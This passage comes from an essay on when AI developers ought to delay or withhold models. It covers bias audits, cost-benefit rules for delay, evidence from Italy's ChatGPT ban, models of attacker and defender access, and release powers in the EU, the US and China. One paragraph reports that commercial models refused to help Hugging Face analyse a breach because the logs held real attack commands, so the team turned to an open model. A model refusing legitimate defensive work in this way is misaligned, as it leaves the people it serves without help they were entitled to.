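Averages can also hide arbitrary treatment. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3 points overall, but changing the name changed its answer in 15% of pairs, with changes in both directions. A model could have no average gap and still reject many people because of their names.

The result also depends on the task. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with identical qualifications but different signs of gender and ethnicity. They asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. All five gave higher estimates for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average. With GPT-4o-mini acting as a recruiter, the difference was $899.

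Part of this gap came from wording, because the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions used adjectives such as "empathetic", as real references often do. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable separate effect, they accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap.

Both experiments gave the models simple instructions, and the instructions employers write themselves may produce larger gaps. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic details about the employer led to gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, despite instructions to avoid bias.

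Medical audits have found larger differences. Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same symptoms but different descriptions of the patient. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups, and advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports an audit of three Chinese models in which Alibaba's Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication.

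A hospital deciding whether such a model would make care less equal would also need to know how much its own doctors' advice varies with the same descriptions, and to consider overall quality. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that language models sorting emergency patients by urgency handled missing data and unfamiliar conditions better than conventional machine learning did, but also showed bias.

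### Regulating the use instead

The usual argument against withholding a general-purpose model because of bias is that the harm depends on how people use it. Withholding the model would deprive all its users to protect people from the few who use it for hiring. Employers are also easier to regulate than fraudsters, because they have addresses and assets and already have to obey discrimination law. Gao and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk and requires assessments and monitoring, and that New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

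Withholding a new model could worsen unequal treatment if employers kept using an older, more biased model or left decisions to biased managers.

One reply is that a single model can repeat the same mistake for thousands of employers. Suppose a qualified woman applies for ten jobs and each employer has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten use one model that gives each of them the same result, the chance is one in five. The average number of wrong rejections per applicant is two in both cases, but with the shared model they all fall on the same people, who may be unable to find work at all.

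A lawsuit against Workday, which sells screening software to employers, makes a similar complaint. According to Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, the plaintiff says Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him. On 22 June 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco let most of the newer claims proceed, including one that the software treats gaps in a person's employment history as a sign of disability. Workday says its tools look only at qualifications and don't make hiring decisions. The court has not yet ruled whether the tools discriminated.

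People may also never learn that a model treated them unfairly. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites surveys in which more than 80% of American employers used AI in hiring, but says there have been few lawsuits, partly because applicants often don't know that AI was used. An applicant who does know still can't see how the model would have rated her if her application had carried a man's name.

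These are good reasons to doubt that lawsuits alone will protect applicants. They support telling applicants when software screens them, and requiring audits that don't depend on a victim coming forward. They are weaker reasons to withhold the model. Different employers give a model different instructions and job descriptions, so its mistakes will vary somewhat between them. A shared model is also easier to test than thousands of managers, and if a developer hosts it, one correction can reach every employer. If the weights are open, the developer can't correct every copy, but regulators can still act against the employers.

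Regulating how a model is used works less well when people use it directly, with no one checking its output. Someone who asks a chatbot at home whether a pain needs urgent treatment has no hospital to check the answer. Only the developer can test whether the advice changes with irrelevant details about the patient. If the differences are large enough to endanger people, the developer should withhold medical advice from the new version, or delay the whole version if it can't withhold that advice separately. The same applies to demeaning pictures, which do harm as soon as someone sees them.

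### Disagreement over what counts as bias

Governments disagree about which differences a developer should correct. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, treats many efforts to promote diversity as a source of bias. One of its examples closely matches the Gemini episode: a model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into these models unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

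The order covers only government purchases, so a company can still release a model to anyone else, whereas China requires tests for discrimination before release. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office, told agencies to add the rules to their contracts and update their purchasing policies by March 2026. Agencies can ask for bias test results and details of any changes a company made to comply with foreign regulations. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its own buyers in a notice. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, points out that the guidance bans no particular model and mostly asks sellers for information. But an agency can end the contract of a seller that refuses to fix a violation, and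 under the order the seller then pays for removing the model.

Both sides of this dispute should object to a model that rejects an applicant because of her race. The order lists discrimination by race or sex among its objections, so a preference for either Black or white names would count as bias. Both sides can also agree that a picture of the Founding Fathers should be accurate.

They disagree more about requests that leave the answer open. If someone asks for 100 pictures of an American surgeon, a developer could match the current profession, where most surgeons are men, or show equal numbers of men and women. It could also leave the model's output uncorrected, which might exaggerate the real imbalance. The order criticises "manipulation of racial or sexual representation", but someone worried about Imagen's stereotypes might consider the same adjustment a correction. A developer can address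 this disagreement better by letting users choose the mix and publishing its default than by withholding the model.

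## Weighing harms against lost benefits

When a company withholds a model because it is biased or useful to criminals, people who would have used it well go without its benefits. Whether a delay is worth that loss depends on how much harm it prevents and whether the company could prevent the same harm just as quickly after release.

### A rule for delays

Suppose a model brings its users a benefit of *b* a month and causes harm of *h0* a month, measured in the same units. Both figures count only what the model adds to existing tools. People will use it until a better model replaces it *N* months from now, on a date the company can't change. If the company first spends *t* months on safeguards, harm falls to *h1* a month, but users have the model for only *N − t* months. The two choices are worth:

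*release now = N(b − h0)*

*delay = (N − t)(b − h1)*

If the company cannot add the safeguards after release, delay is therefore better when:

*N(h0 − h1) > t(b − h1)*

The left side is the harm that safeguards would prevent if they were in place for all *N* months. The right side is the net benefit of the safer version that users miss while they wait.

Suppose a model has a useful life of 12 months and provides 100 units of benefit a month, while causing 30 units of harm that safeguards would cut to 10. Over 12 months, the safeguards would prevent 240 units of harm. Each month of delay would lose 90 units of net benefit, so the company can justify waiting up to about 2.7 months to add them. If the model would be obsolete after six months, the limit falls to about 1.3 months.

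The answer changes if the company hosts the model and can add the same safeguards after release just as fast. With two months of work, the choices compare as follows:

| Choice | Months without safeguards | Months with safeguards | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now and never add safeguards | 12 | 0 | 840 |
| Wait two months, then release | 0 | 10 | 900 |
| Release now and add safeguards after two months | 2 | 10 | 1,040 |

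Waiting is better than never fixing the model, but worse by 140 than fixing it while people use it. That 140 is the net benefit of the first two months, when the model does 100 of good and 30 of harm a month. Delay would be better only if the harm in those months exceeded the benefit, or if it included some irreversible loss that the monthly average leaves out.

Most real cases fall in between, because companies can often fix a released model but take longer over it. If the work takes *s* months after release instead of *t* months before, delay pays when:

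*s(h0 − h1) > t(b − h1)*

In the example, a two-month delay is worthwhile only if the same work would take more than nine months after release. The rule can favour waiting even for a hosted product, such as Grok's image editor. xAI took 16 days after launch to restrict edits of real people. If it could have added the restriction by delaying launch for two days, waiting was the better choice unless the fixed editor's daily net benefit was more than eight times the daily harm that the restriction prevented.

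If an early release has a probability *p* of causing a permanent loss *L* that waiting would avoid, *pL* is added to the left side. In the hosted example, a two-month delay breaks even when *pL* is 140, such as a 1% chance of losing 14,000.

### Waiting to learn

The rule treats the figures as known, but a developer often doesn't know whether a model will do more good than harm. Suppose a new open-weight model has an 80% chance of doing 100 units of net good over 20 months and a 20% chance of doing 300 units of net harm. Publishing it now has an expected value of +20, which favours publishing it. But if two months of testing would reveal which kind of model it is, the developer could test it first and publish it only if it is good. Testing first would lose a tenth of the benefit but raise the expected value to 72 (80% of 90).

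Economists call the extra 52 units the value of the option to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how businesses should adopt AI, uses the standard result that a firm should generally demand more than a positive expected value before making an irreversible investment with uncertain returns. A company that hosts its model has a weaker reason to wait. If it would learn as much from two months of public use as from two months of testing, it could release the model at once and withdraw it after 30 units of harm if it proved bad, for an expected value of 74.

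*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models two ways of learning about a technology. People can learn by developing and using it, which is risky if they can't reverse the consequences, or by waiting, which is safer but postpones the benefits. The paper argues that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments now looks premature, because stronger models have not caused significant harm and building them has taught us a lot. The point about learning is fair, but the claim about harm is hard to accept after Grok generated millions of sexualised images, unless "significant" means catastrophic.

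### What Italy lost without ChatGPT

To use the rule, a company needs an estimate of *b*. Some evidence comes from Italy, which went four weeks without ChatGPT in 2023 after an order from its privacy regulator. Researchers could treat the ban as a natural experiment because it was sudden, was imposed for reasons unrelated to the economy, and did not affect neighbouring countries.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They measured how Italian users' activity changed between the four working days before the ban and the four after it, then subtracted the change among users in Austria, France and Spain over the same days.

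The researchers found no significant change in Italians' overall output, but one routine kind of work declined. The chance that a user closed an "issue" (a reported bug or task) on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, a large drop relative to the average of 1.4%. People with newer accounts, whom the researchers treated as less experienced, seemed to produce slightly more without ChatGPT, though the evidence for this weakened after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Project owners also accepted more of these users' proposed changes, and that result survived the correction.

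One possible explanation is that beginners had been wasting time on ChatGPT's mistakes. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted beginners. Today's models write far better code, so a similar ban would probably hurt programmers more now.

Italians also found ways around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 percentage points above the expected level on the first working day and averaged 21 points above it that week. Use of the hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9%. GitHub's coding assistant, which ran on OpenAI's technology, remained available during the ban.

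Other estimates of the same ban's effects are very different. An earlier version of the research, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), followed about 8,000 professional GitHub users and reported that Italians' output halved for two working days before recovering. The 2024 paper replaces that version. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that Italian developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. It also points out that people who evade a ban dilute its measured effect. For example, if 30% of the developers had kept using ChatGPT, a measured fall of 8.7% would imply a fall of about 12% among the rest.

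Investors reacted more clearly than programmers did. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) ranked listed Italian companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or assist with, and matched them with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The more exposed companies lost about 9% of their value during the ban relative to the less exposed ones. Smaller and newer companies lost the most, perhaps because ChatGPT had been helping them compete with larger rivals.

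The 9% is the gap between exposed and unexposed companies, not the loss to Italy's stock market as a whole. If exposed companies had fallen by 4.5% and equally valuable unexposed ones had risen by 4.5%, the gap would be the same but the total loss would be zero. Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant change in the market as a whole, although they caution that such a change is hard to measure. Exposed companies' shares didn't recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned, so investors may have been reacting to the prospect of further regulation as well as to the loss of the tool.

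*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), the published version of the study by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, focuses on financial analysts. Analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and the ban made forecasts less accurate. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell shares also widened, which makes trading more expensive.

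The Italian evidence is an imperfect guide to the benefits lost by delaying a new model. The ban took away a tool that people had already built into their work, whereas a delay leaves them with the previous version. But four weeks is too short to measure slower losses, such as a company that never starts or a medical discovery that comes a year late.

### What users say AI is worth

Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so company revenue understates the benefit to users. Economists try to measure the rest as consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026. They offered each person a randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for a month. They then used the share who refused each amount to estimate how much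 compensation users would need.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average compensation for a month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median compensation for a month | About $3 | About $11 |
| American users, million | 99 | 115 |
| Consumer surplus, $ billion a year | 116 | 172 |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates the consumer surplus from generative AI at $183 billion a year as of July 2026. Collis had earlier estimated it at $97 billion for 2024. The average value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, so the increase over those months came from new users. The total is the average monthly value per user multiplied by the number of users and by 12, and it depends heavily on a minority who value AI highly. If every user had placed the median value on it, the total for 2026 would have been about $16 billion.

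These figures could be too low. The researchers counted no valuation above $500, although 12% of people refused that amount, and losing AI for a year might harm someone more than 12 times as much as losing it for a month. The figures could also be too high, since nobody in the survey had to give anything up. The researchers left out harms to other people, loss of skills and any effect on scientific discovery.

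*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues, found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth still appeared small. Consumer surplus could still be large, because someone who gets free help with a tax form or a recipe may benefit without adding to measured output.

The biggest problem with using the survey for a release decision is that it asked about losing every AI tool. Someone who can't use one company's new model can use its old one or a rival's. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) examined card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that users increasingly treat the main services as close substitutes. Depending on the provider, only 20% to 45% of paying customers were still with it a year later. Customers also switched more often around major model releases,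 so they do care about having a better model.

The $183 billion comes to about $15 billion a month. If a new model added 2% to that value, delaying it by a month would cost American consumers about $300 million. Victims reported $893 million in AI-linked losses to the FBI in 2025, or about $74 million a month for all models together. Many victims don't report fraud, and the 2% is only an assumption, but on these figures fraud alone would rarely justify delaying a major model for long. The comparison leaves out deepfakes, privacy loss and other harms with no market price.

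### Attackers and defenders find substitutes at different speeds

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a delay that affects some groups more than others, whereas the calculation so far has assumed that it affects everyone equally. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may steal a model, copy it by studying its answers, or use a foreign equivalent. Small hospitals and volunteer programmers often have none of these options, so a restriction meant to slow attackers could slow defenders more.

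Each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant rate λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. After *T* years, the chance that it still has no substitute is:

*e^(−λT)*

This is also how much an immediate release would increase the group's chance of having the ability at that date. Commey uses 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders as an illustrative baseline, and works through a case in which defenders are much faster.

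| | Average wait, attackers | Average wait, defenders | Access added after one year, attackers | Access added after one year, defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.05 years | 1.43 years | 39% | 50% |
| Fast defenders | 5 years | 8 months | 82% | 22% |

Withholding gives attackers more time with the ability than defenders if and only if attackers find substitutes faster. Even then, release may be the wrong choice, because the ability can be more useful for attack than for defence. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find a substitute in six months on average and defenders in two years, but attackers get five times as much use from the model. Release adds slightly more to attack (0.68) than to defence (0.61).

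The model also includes opportunistic attackers, who have little skill and rarely look for a substitute when a tool is unavailable. They are more like a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate than a state agency that attacks a power grid. Almost all of the ability they get from a public release is new to them, since they would have had hardly any of it otherwise.

A head start for selected defenders works only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do this at a rate of μ per year, the chance of success within a window of *T* years is:

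*μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T))*

Here λ is the attackers' rate. Suppose defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers need three months (λ = 4). A one-year head start then succeeds only 11% of the time. Extending it forever would barely help, because attackers usually find a substitute before defenders are ready. With Commey's baseline figures, in which defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, the same head start succeeds 70% of the time.

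Commey recommends tying a defender-first release to milestones such as tested patches rather than to a date. Anthropic set no such condition when it restricted Mythos Preview.

### When each release policy does best

Commey's full model compares four policies: controlled access on the company's servers, a defender-first release that ends with open weights, immediate release of the weights with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. For each policy, it sums benefits minus harms over time, giving less weight to later years, then subtracts a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. At baseline, even removable safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. Unlike Commey's model, the game by Landolt and colleagues has a single attacker, who can't find a substitute independently.

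In the baseline case, a defender-first release narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards. The best window is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating that as a recommendation, partly because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. Since most of the inputs are guesses, Commey also ran the model with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, and with a second set that used wider ranges. The inputs varied include each group's speed, the amount of ordinary misuse and the size of irreversible losses.

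| Policy | Share of settings where it is best | Share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first release | 31.3% | About 24% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Publishing weights with safeguards did best in 43.6% of the combinations Commey chose to try. These shares are not the probabilities that each policy is the right decision, because nobody knows which combination is closest to the real world. The shares also depend on the ranges tested. With narrower ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7% of settings.

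How the shares change with each input is more informative. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of settings when ordinary misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. How quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes made less difference, with the share for controlled access falling from 25.3% to 12.9% as they got faster. Ordinary misuse, which company frameworks mostly ignore, can therefore matter more to the choice of policy than the sophisticated attackers those frameworks concentrate on.

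Some of Commey's assumptions favour open release. At baseline, publishing weights with safeguards yields more than four times the benefit of controlled access (0.34 against 0.08). That is plausible if controlled access means a few vetted partners, but much less so if it means a chatbot that anyone can use through a website, which provides most of the consumer surplus measured above. Controlled access did much better when Commey reduced the other policies' advantage in benefits. Commey also counts harms and benefits two years away only about half as much as immediate ones, and didn't vary that discount rate.

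Open weights have benefits that a survey of chatbot users would miss. Commey describes how Hugging Face investigated the break-in of July 2026. Its staff asked commercial models to analyse records of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model, which it ran on its own machines. A vetted emergency mode for hosted models could have met the same need without the release of any weights, but only if the provider had set it up beforehand.

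### What a total leaves out

A positive total doesn't show who bears the losses. Suppose a release gives ten million people $5 each and helps fraudsters steal $2,000 from each of 20,000 others. The benefits are $50 million and the losses $40 million, for a net gain of $10 million. In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting such a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Here each winner could pay $4 and keep $1. But the test doesn't require them to pay, so the release would pass even if the victims were never compensated.

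The total also counts every dollar equally. If the victims are poor pensioners, and a dollar matters twice as much to them as to the people who benefit, their losses count as $80 million and the harms of release outweigh the benefits. A levy on AI companies to refund victims would address much of this objection in the case of fraud, but it would do little for someone who dies or whose intimate images spread online.

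Consent is a separate problem. People who use a chatbot have chosen to use it, but a woman whose photograph a stranger alters has agreed to nothing and may get no benefit from the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked users how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month. The equivalent question for her is how much she would accept to let strangers share fake nude pictures of her. Many people would refuse any sum. The harm then has no finite price, and an economist can't complete the calculation without capping her answer, as the survey capped its valuations at $500.

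Some philosophers think weighing total harms against total benefits is the wrong way to decide such cases. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that adding up everyone's welfare treats different people as if they were one person, who might sensibly accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow. When the loss falls on one person and the gain on another, nobody has traded a loss for a gain of their own. Scanlon's refusal to add up small complaints has a similar basis. Steven Kelman argued in "Cost-Benefit Analysis: An Ethical Critique" (1981) that an act can be wrong even if its benefits exceed its costs, and that putting a price on some things makes people value them less.

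Someone also has to decide what to count before weighing harms against benefits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the planning stage determines which impacts a risk assessment emphasises, whom it consults and how much risk it accepts. A company that counts the time its users save but not the distress of people depicted in deepfakes can make almost any release look worthwhile.

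### The case for calculating anyway

A company that delays a model trades lost benefits against prevented harms, whether or not it calculates them. If it delays a model worth $300 million a month to its users for one month and prevents 1,000 frauds, it has in effect spent $300,000 to prevent each one. It may have good reasons, but it should know the figure, especially if the same money could have prevented many more frauds through better checks at banks.

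Ignoring such figures can lead to avoidable deaths. In "The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving" (1996), Tammy Tengs and John Graham examined 185 life-saving measures in the United States and estimated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones would have saved about 60,000 more lives a year. Each of those lives belonged to someone the existing choices had failed to protect, so concern for individuals is itself a reason to compare costs.

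Calculation also helps people who are easy to overlook. The victims of a harmful release can sue and talk to reporters, while people who would have benefited from a withheld model usually never learn what they missed. A company that fears bad publicity may therefore delay too long. Commey notes that a company's finances can push it to release either too late or too early, because restricted access can protect its revenue, while an early release can win customers and leave other people to bear the harm from misuse.

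John Harsanyi offered a deeper defence in "Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility" (1955), arguing that someone with an equal chance of being anyone in society would choose the arrangement with the highest average welfare. If a society decides many releases this way, most people should gain from some decisions what they lose from others. But this doesn't hold for a group that keeps losing. For example, a rise in average welfare is little comfort to a woman who faces a greater risk from each new image generator.

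Appealing to rights doesn't remove the need to weigh harms against benefits either. Almost every useful product creates some chance that someone will suffer a serious wrong, and a right never to face such a chance would rule out cars and telephones as well as AI. Nozick, who defended strict rights, recognised that he needed some account of how much risk people may impose on each other. It is hard to see how to set that limit without considering the risky activity's benefits.

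A company can use rights to decide which safeguards are compulsory and the delay rule to decide how long to work on the others. It could refuse to launch an image editor that undresses real people, however many users want it, because the people in the pictures haven't consented. If the editor also drew too few women as surgeons, the company could estimate how much another month of work would reduce that bias and what users would lose by waiting.

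## Who has the power to stop a release

A developer can withhold its own model for any reason. Anyone else needs a legal power to stop a release over fraud, deepfakes or bias, and most of those powers apply only once people are using the model.

| Who decides | Before release? | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The company's leaders | Yes | Whatever the company chooses |
| European Commission | Rarely | A breach of the AI Act, or serious concern about a risk across the EU |
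| California, New York and Illinois | No | Whether the company met its disclosure duties |
| China's internet regulator | Yes | Whether a public service passes a security assessment |
| A court hearing an injury claim | No | Whether a defect in the product caused the injury |

### Inside the company

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and recommends whether to release the model. The company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a safety committee of directors can reverse their decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that this committee could halt a release. At Anthropic, the 2025 versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy left the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who reported to the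 board.

These procedures cover only the short list of dangers in each framework, not everyday harms such as flattery or deepfakes.

Directors also cannot overrule a decision they don't know about. Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025) that in 2022 Sam Altman told OpenAI's board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. When the director Helen Toner asked for proof, she found that the panel had approved only one. The board fired Altman a year later but took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Directors who blocked a popular model could face similar pressure, although this dispute was not over a particular release.

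Outsiders usually see a "system card", a report on the model's tests and safeguards. They seldom learn from it who objected to the release or why the leaders disagreed. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the safety practices emerging at AI companies may undermine established risk management, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before analysing the risks.

### The European Union

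The EU's AI Act lets companies release a model without prior approval. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before launch. If they find a risk unacceptable, they add safeguards and reassess it, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they must repeat this until every identified risk is acceptable. The Code can therefore oblige a company to hold back a model, but the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and shows them to the Commission's AI Office in an unredacted framework.

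Threats to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, count as a possible systemic risk. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT pointed out that the Act's preamble gives bias and loss of privacy as examples, and criticized the draft for leaving both out of its main list of risks. The final Code also omits them from the four risks that every signatory must assess, though signatories must consider them. When the Commission announced enforcement in July 2026, it listed threats to fundamental rights among the dangers that developers of the most advanced models must address, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

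The definition of systemic risk makes this power harder to apply. The definition, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Hiring bias fits it poorly, since GPT-3.5 was more biased against Black applicants than newer, much more capable models. Unmasking anonymous writers fits better, because it depends on the model's skill at piecing clues together. Widespread fraud might also qualify if it depended on a frontier ability, because the EU's definition, unlike California's, doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident.

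The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Under *Article 93*, it may ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It may also ask for safeguards if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level. The company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The article doesn't specify how many victims or how much damage would justify a recall.

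A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models before release. A recall couldn't retrieve open weights that people had already downloaded.

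The Commission may struggle to use these powers quickly. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100 staff in the AI safety unit. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

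### Europe's ban on undressing tools

The EU has one much clearer rule that blocks releases over non-existential harms. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, as well as systems that make child abuse material. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that a company may not put a system on the market without adequate technical safeguards against such images. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone suffered a particular level of harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

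The ban might not have covered much of what Grok produced. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes wording that refers to a person's "intimate parts" and to "sexually explicit activities". A fake picture of a woman in a bikini shows neither, at least on a narrow reading, but many of Grok's victims complained of such pictures. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 and could clarify whether the ban covers them.

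Enforcement has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU after the ban took effect. National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, but by March only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced that the Commission had also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools off their services. That may have more effect than pursuing small websites one at a time, because many people find these tools through app stores and search engines.

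### The United States

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion a year. The law also protects whistleblowers.

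SB 53 could forbid the release of a dangerous model only indirectly. If a company's framework promises to withhold models with certain abilities, releasing one would break the law. The company can change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. This indirect ban doesn't cover most everyday harms, because the frameworks leave them out.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a comparable ban. Both bans would have covered only mass casualties or very large losses.

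Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An audit could reveal that a company ignored its own rules. But Illinois, like the other two states, relies on disclosure and doesn't give officials a general veto over new models.

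Federal testing is mostly voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tests some models before release under agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first such agreements in August 2024. President Biden had ordered companies to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported in November that Congress had not regulated AI and that Trump had so far encouraged companies to police themselves, though he was open to more safeguards.

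The government can still restrict access to a model without a licensing law, as it did in June 2026 when it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. But that order concerned hacking, and no federal agency has a comparable power designed for fraud or bias.

### China's test before public launch

China comes closest to a licensing system that covers everyday harms. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In practice, this requirement covers public chatbots. Local officials test the model themselves before the national office approves it. The CAC can order a company to suspend a service,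 and can have foreign services blocked.

A technical document called TC260-003, published in early 2024, set out what a company has to test. China turned it into a national standard in 2025 with much the same approach. The document lists 31 risks:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, pornography, false information | 50 |
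| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, religion, sex, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of individual rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, use of a person's likeness | 20 |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate medical information | 20 |

The company has to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions, test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and get acceptable answers to 90%. It needs a second bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300. A third bank, also of at least 500, contains questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, politics and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. This limit discourages companies from passing the test with a chatbot that avoids every delicate subject.

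The company must also check its training data. It can't use a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful, and staff must read at least 4,000 items.

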